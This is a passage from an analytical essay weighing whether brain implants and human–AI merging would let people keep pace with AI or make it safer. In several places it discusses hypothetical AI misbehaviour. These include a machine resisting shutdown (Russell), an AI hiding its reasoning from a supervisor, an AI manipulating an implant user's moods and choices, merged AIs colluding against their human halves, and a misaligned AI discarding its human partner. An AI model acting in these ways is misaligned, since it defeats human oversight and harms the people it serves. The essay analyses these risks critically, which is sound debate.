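The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against brain implants as a route to greater intelligence before Neuralink existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he pointed out that people can get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding in the brain. Bernal had raised much the same objection to his own cylinder. Bostrom added that the retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that the brain has a large visual cortex to interpret them. More data would do little good unless the rest of the brain could use it faster. Upgrading the rest would mean building an artificial replacement for most of the brain, and anyone who could do that would already have human-level AI and would not need to implant it.

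He was just as doubtful about sending thoughts directly from one mind to another. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain represents concepts in its own way. Thoughts would have to be translated between brains, and people already use language for that.

Musk could reply that Bostrom's point about the eyes concerns input, while his complaint is mainly about output. Zheng and Meister's work is harder to answer because they found similar limits on both.

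They estimated that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist hits ten keys a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit a letter. They then looked for tasks that aren't limited by finger speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a player who memorizes one in 5.5 seconds takes in roughly 12 bits per second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking as turning. If their hands were the main limit, turning should take much longer. A record-holder who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

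Zheng and Meister calculated that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and that a single neuron in the cortex carries about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour. They do not know why behaviour is so slow. But if the limit lies between the senses and the muscles, an implant in the motor cortex won't remove it. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through a brain link than over the telephone.

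*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested and gives about 39 for speech across 17 languages. The two estimates differ partly because they account differently for how predictable speech is. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts the general picture and puts the ceiling at 50 bits per second (Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*). A megabit per second is still 20,000 times that ceiling, so the higher estimates hardly help Musk's case.

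Angle's company, Paradromics, does have a good reason to want faster implants. In a separate article, it estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits per second, far more than the person consciously decides. Someone who chooses to pick up a cup doesn't choose the angle of each finger. A paralysed person with a robotic arm might therefore need a link much faster than 10 bits per second to move it naturally. Paradromics also says it wants to restore experience as well as function, and sight or touch would take a lot of data too.

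Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains where extra bandwidth should stop helping. He distinguishes between the signals an implant can record, the brain states that software can identify in them, and what the person means to express. More electrodes improve the recording, reduce errors and can spare the user some effort. But a speech implant may also pick up words that the user is reading, imagining or deciding not to say. The user has to select or confirm the right ones, which takes time however many electrodes there are.

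Jiang also leaves open the possibility that people may form plans or meanings faster than they can express them in speech, since nobody has measured human output except through the body. Musk believes they do. He told Urban that the brain compresses concepts into words, which the listener has to decompress, and that a lot is lost in the process. His example was a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture clearly but would need many words to describe.

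This is the best argument for a faster link, which would be very useful to artists and engineers if the argument were right. But people tend to overestimate the detail in their own minds. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table, which they usually do badly. A mental picture may contain much less information than a photograph. Musk also admitted to Fridman that compression can be useful because it forces people to work out what matters, and that people with faster links would probably become "far more verbose". If so, some of the extra bits would add nothing useful.

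### Would the person still be thinking?

A defender of implants could accept that the person will stay slow and let the AI do most of the work, as Kurzweil expects. The person would supply the goals. Musk suggested something like this to Fridman when he described people as a possible "source of will". He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy, and that AI might serve people in the same way.

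This is a more promising idea than matching AI bit for bit, but it weakens the case for more bandwidth, because goals don't take many bits to communicate. The head of a large company can set thousands of employees to work with a short email because the employees already know most of what they need. Similarly, an AI system that knows its user well could do a great deal with a typed sentence, which doesn't require surgery.

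The person may still want to check what the AI is doing, and then speed matters again. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) built a simple model of this in which AI ability grows exponentially and a person can add as much machinery as they like. But Kitamura assumes that the brain must do the thinking on which real consent depends, and that it can exchange information with the machine no faster than it can process that information. The brain therefore limits the person's capacity for real consent, and AI eventually exceeds that limit. Kitamura proposes raising the limit by adding brain tissue grown from stem cells, though he expects large amounts of it to threaten the person's identity.

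The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the model is not independent evidence that implants will fail. It does make clear that the pair can go only as fast as the person if the person has to understand and approve each important step. Without that requirement, the pair can go as fast as the AI, but it is hard to see in what sense the person has kept up.

### Will implants arrive in time?

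Musk told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities might be able to use the technology in about 8 to 10 years, between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for disabled people. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* immediately rejected the forecast because Musk had not explained how he would get from crude recordings to a link with the whole mind. The novelist Ramez Naam, whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take 50 years for people to start getting implants for reasons other than disability, though he hoped he was wrong.

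With months to go, Musk's forecast looks almost certain to fail. In 2024 he said that Neuralink should consider healthy people only after thousands of patients had used the implant for years with minimal risk. Neuralink has had a little over 30 participants. Fridman asked Musk that year when he could get an implant, and Musk said "probably less than 10 years", so the expected wait had barely changed in seven years.

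His bandwidth forecast requires even faster growth. To get from 8 bits per second in August 2024 to a megabit per second in August 2029, the rate would have to double about every three and a half months. At that pace, it would reach almost 2,000 bits per second by December 2026. In the cursor test, that would mean nearly 200 correct clicks every second, more than anyone could deliberately make.

AI has moved much faster since 2017. Musk told Urban that year that AI could beat the best Go players but could not yet win at complex video games such as Dota 2. OpenAI's system beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that the length of task an AI system could finish about half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks were mostly in software, and their length was measured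 by how long they take a skilled person. If that trend continued through a two-year implant trial, AI systems could handle tasks about eleven times as long at the end as at the start. The trend may not last, but implants would still be far behind.

AI could also speed up implant development by designing better electrodes or decoding signals more accurately, though implants would still need long trials. And if it takes superintelligence to produce a good enough implant, people will get the implant after the superintelligence. Musk wanted to avoid that order. He told Urban that people should not develop digital superintelligence "too far before" they could merge with it.

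## Would merging make AI less dangerous?

If Neuralink or one of its competitors builds a fast, safe link to the brain before anyone builds superintelligence, people might keep pace with AI for a while. They wouldn't necessarily be safer, because a better connection to an AI doesn't make the AI more trustworthy. Altman, Musk and Kurzweil each have an argument that a closer connection would also make AI less of a threat.

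### One team

Altman made his case in *The Merge*, a blog post of 2017 (Vance's article about Neuralink has the same title). He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media were shaping what people do and feel. It might end with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People and superhuman AI will both want to be the dominant species, and only one of them can be.
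2. Two species that want the same thing, when only one can have it, will come into conflict.
3. If people and AI merge, they can form one team whose members all care about each other.
4. So a merge is probably the best outcome people can hope for.

The first premise assumes that AI will want to dominate, but Altman doesn't explain why it would. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a better reason to expect conflict. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argues that a machine with almost any objective will try to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off, because both help it achieve the objective. But if the conflict comes from the machine's objective, the conflict will last until that objective changes.

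The third premise is much weaker. Alignment researchers are trying to create a team of people and machines who all care about each other, and Altman doesn't say how electrodes or chatbots would create one. People have fought each other despite belonging to the same species. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, objected in an online comment that people would first need an aligned AI to link with. If they had one, they wouldn't need the link for safety, and the AI could build it later if they still wanted it.

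Shulman's objection seems right about a superintelligence that is either fully aligned or hostile. It is weaker for an AI that mostly does what people want but occasionally goes badly wrong, since closer supervision might catch the mistakes. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav collected several ways an implant might help. The user might follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and notice an attempt to hide something. The AI could also propose outcomes and read from the user's brain how desirable each one seems, which might teach it more about human values than typed instructions do.

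A person at a keyboard can already inspect an AI's reasoning and rate its suggestions, so niplav concludes that most proposals for merging only speed up existing methods. If an implant makes a supervisor twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. If the trend that Kwa and colleagues found continues, a twofold advantage might not last a year.

### Can an AI be part of you?

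Musk hopes to prevent the conflict by making the AI part of the person. He told Urban that if AIs are separate from people and vastly more intelligent, nobody can be sure that their goals will be compatible with human interests. In his view, the more an AI is "other", the more likely it is to turn on us. He argues that with a fast enough link to the brain, the AI would no longer be other, because it would serve the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system.

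The argument uses how the AI would feel to its user as evidence of what the AI would do. Urban wrote in Wait But Why that disagreeing with a merged AI would feel like an internal debate. That could make a misaligned AI more dangerous, because someone with Musk's implant, unlike someone arguing with a chatbot, might mistake the AI's suggestions for their own thoughts.

The comparison with the limbic system doesn't help much either. niplav calls it "leaky", because the two parts of the brain are not like two agents with different goals, one much cleverer than the other. They evolved together in the same bodies, so they survived or died together. An AI company would train its model separately from the person and connect it afterwards. Even in the brain, the cortex does not always serve the limbic system, for example when someone on a diet resists food they crave.

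Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe how an AI with access to the brain could steer its user. They discuss brain foundation models, which learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings. A model controlling a paralysed person's robotic arm could detect the brain preparing a movement before the person is aware of deciding to move. If trained only for performance, it might move the arm before the person had made up their mind. A model trained to increase engagement might learn to nudge the user's moods and choices, and the user might then invent reasons for those choices.

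An implant's user can't check how the model has read a brain signal the way a typist can check a word on the screen. The model may also act within milliseconds, too fast for the user to intervene. Over time, the brain adapts to the device, which could make the user more dependent on it or easier to influence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts and need a lot of cooperation from the user. They are warning mainly about the kind of implant Musk wants to build, which would do much more than move a cursor.

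They also mention an Australian woman whose implant predicted her epileptic seizures. The company that made it collapsed, and when surgeons removed the device, she described the removal as "taking away a part of me". Musk is probably right, then, that a machine can come to feel like part of a person, but that feeling did not give the woman control over her implant.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that brain models owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality, as doctors and lawyers do. The law would enforce these duties, and a "guardian model" would ensure that brain signals the user isn't aware of supported conscious decisions and never triggered an action alone. This seems a sensible protection against a greedy company, but it is much less reassuring against superintelligence, because somebody would also have to align the guardian and make it very hard to fool.

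An implant that only reads from the brain would be safer. niplav points out that an AI couldn't use it to take over the user's nervous system, though it could still learn a lot about the user's psychology. But Musk's plan needs signals in both directions, since the AI's answers are supposed to arrive as the user's own thoughts. People have no practice at resisting manipulation through their neurons, unlike manipulation through speech, which they have long had to deal with.

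Even a simple AI can change what people want without an implant. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that algorithms designed to get more clicks on social media learned to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to please. Altman gave a similar example in his 2017 post, writing that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. He offered this as evidence that the merge was under way, but it is also evidence that a closer connection to a machine can advance the machine's objective while harming the user.

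The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson worries about the companies as well as the AI. She argues that control of the interface will largely determine whether a merged mind benefits its owner or a corporation. An advertising company could use brain data to read people's intentions, and a device that also stimulates the brain could change those intentions. Hackers are another danger. Urban, who was enthusiastic about Neuralink, imagined terrorists using implants to recruit millions of people without their knowing it.

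### Would the AI have human values?

Kurzweil's argument assumes a more gradual kind of merging, in which people extend their own minds a little at a time and each extension takes on the values of the mind it joins. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that AI would be so deeply embedded in people's bodies and brains that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". There would then never be a separate superintelligence to align.

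This is the best of the three arguments if the extensions work like the brain. Artificial tissue that copied the neocortex's design and learned alongside it for years might well come to share its owner's values. But engineers do not know how to build such tissue, so a company that wanted to sell a mental upgrade soon would connect the brain to a language model, which engineers can already build. The model's values would come mostly from its training.

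The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that computers could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, and the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil more or less agreed in a 2001 reply to Stephen Hawking, who had suggested connecting brains to computers. Kurzweil supported connecting them, but thought it would let people keep pace for only a couple more decades. If the brain ends up as a millionth of the combined mind, its values will prevail only if the rest of that mind is built to respect them, so people would still have to solve the alignment problem.

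The hybrid would also have to compete with AI systems that have no human part, and its own slow human part would hold it back. In the 2000s, teams of people and computers could beat computers playing chess alone, but today a person who overrules a top program usually makes its play worse. niplav similarly expects the human part to make merged systems lose to AI alone, partly because AI may come to think in concepts that are laborious to translate for the person. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to get rid of its human partner, who might interfere with its plans.

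Governments could require a human partner in every powerful AI system. This might work, but much of the safety would then come from the law. A similar law could instead require AI systems to get human approval through an ordinary screen.

### Billions of merged people

Musk has another argument, which doesn't depend on any single AI being trustworthy. He told Urban he feared that a small group might monopolize the power of AI, or that the AI itself might go rogue. He wanted everyone who would like an AI extension to have one, so that "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide the future together. Earlier, while discussing spreading AI research widely, he had compared AI to Superman's powers. He said it's fine if everyone comes from Krypton, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality is a problem. Urban applied this to merged people and concluded that there would be "lots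 of checks and balances".

The argument that merging would guard against a monopoly on AI is a serious one. A dictator would find it harder to control people who each had a superhuman adviser. But a personal AI assistant on a phone would provide much of the same protection, so the argument mainly supports distributing AI widely.

The argument works less well against AI that goes rogue. A few companies would probably supply the AI half of most pairs. If one company's model had a dangerous flaw, hundreds of millions of people would have the same flaw in their heads, and they could hardly be relied on to check each other. The AI halves might even cooperate against the human halves.

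Checks and balances also require that defenders can stop an attack. They might be able to stop fraud or propaganda, but a single person could release a deadly engineered virus. If one person in a hundred million wanted to do so, a world of eight billion merged people would contain eighty of them, each with superhuman help. The other merged people might develop vaccines very quickly, but whether that would be quick enough depends on biology and logistics, and Musk's argument doesn't show that it would be.

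### Is surgery the right answer?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake somewhere. This doesn't prove that the surgery would fail, but Russell can answer Musk's question about why anyone would choose another direction, because he proposes building AI differently. Developers usually give a machine a fixed objective, but they can't specify everything people care about. Russell wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask, accept correction and let people switch them off. Nobody knows whether this will work for superintelligence, but it addresses the objective itself, and people wouldn't need implants to benefit.

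Musk could say he tried the cautious approach first. In 2015 he told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligence at all. Two years later he said his warnings had clearly had no effect and he would have to help develop AI in a good way. Altman likewise wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped". But he ended the same post by calling for worldwide coordination on the merge. If governments could coordinate well enough to manage that, they could perhaps also slow AI down until it was safer.

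### Who would merge, and who could refuse?

The policy writer Dean Ball, who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, defends merging in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024). He is less worried about AI attacking people than about people losing their grasp of the world. He expects everyone to have AI workers equivalent to a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with the information and inventions they will produce, though headsets or earbuds might be enough. He also doubts that governments can limit AI without extraordinary surveillance and coercion.

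Ball suggests that an AI with access to brain data might express what users want better than they could, and might also learn tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. This would help with failures caused by vague instructions, but not with an AI that understands people's wishes and has a different objective. Russell points out that such a machine may know that its plan causes problems for people and not count them as problems.

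Ball thinks merging is a personal decision that the state should mostly leave alone. His biggest worry is that people may not really be able to refuse. He expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and thinks governments will eventually have to protect the people who opt out. He deserves credit for raising this, but it is a large problem for a defence based on individual choice. The same competition would also threaten merged people if AI works faster without them.

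The pressure to merge may start well before superintelligence. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) expect the case for merging to grow as AI overtakes people in particular fields, perhaps including moral reasoning. They also warn that people who can't afford the devices may fall behind in their careers and health. Some of the people affected would be too young to choose. According to Olson, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence programme, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment their developing brains.

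The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that most people would never get the choice to merge, because the technology billionaires who already live in gated communities and build bunkers would not let the masses join them in the cloud. Torres also argues that uploaded minds would share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between them dissolved, and would be so unlike us that they would count as a new species, "digital posthumans". If everyone became a digital posthuman, humanity would end, which is the loss merging was supposed to prevent.

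The two objections can't both apply in full. If only a few people merge, humanity survives, but most people remain as exposed to AI as before and also face a merged elite, much as Bernal imagined. If everyone merges, access is no longer a problem, but the second objection applies. Torres is perhaps too sure about access, since mobile phones were once for the rich and billions of people now own one. But even a temporary gap could be dangerous if the first people to merge used their lead to keep others out. The claim about a new species applies mainly to uploading, since a person with a Neuralink implant is plainly still human. If everyone freely chose to upload, whether the end of the species would matter depends partly on whether an uploaded person survives.

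Altman now describes his aims differently. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres sees this as an attempt to calm people who fear for their jobs, and contrasts it with Altman's earlier prediction that humans would either merge with AI or act as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do. The two statements can be reconciled, because Altman could regard merging as the fullest kind of augmentation. But in 2017 he expected superhuman AI to compete with people unless they merged with it, and tools don't compete with their users, so he would need to explain what will keep such an AI a tool.

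### Making people smarter first

Some of the people most worried about AI want to enhance human minds, which need not involve merging with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, has argued that people should give up trying to solve alignment directly and instead make some humans smart enough to solve it. The enhanced people would not be joined to an AI, and would work on the problem while the rest of the world held off on building superintelligence, which Yudkowsky wants governments to prohibit.

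The delay is essential because he doesn't expect enhancement to outpace AI without it. He once compared enhancement to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it alive, which is much harder than working out the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747.

Some critics reply that Yudkowsky's plan is a worse version of OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research. The main difference is that his plan tries to increase the intelligence of people, who mostly have decent values already, whereas OpenAI's tries to give decent values to systems that are already intelligent. Yudkowsky's plan therefore depends on people staying decent as they become much more intelligent, and niplav warns that some might become "drunk with power".

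Enhancement could also speed up the researchers building superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists enhancement among the things that could reduce the danger from AI. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. On those figures, ten years of research would leave a 40% risk, or 30% if enhancement doubled the speed of alignment research. But if enhancement also doubled the speed of the people building superintelligence, they would finish in five years instead of ten, and the risk would again be 40%.
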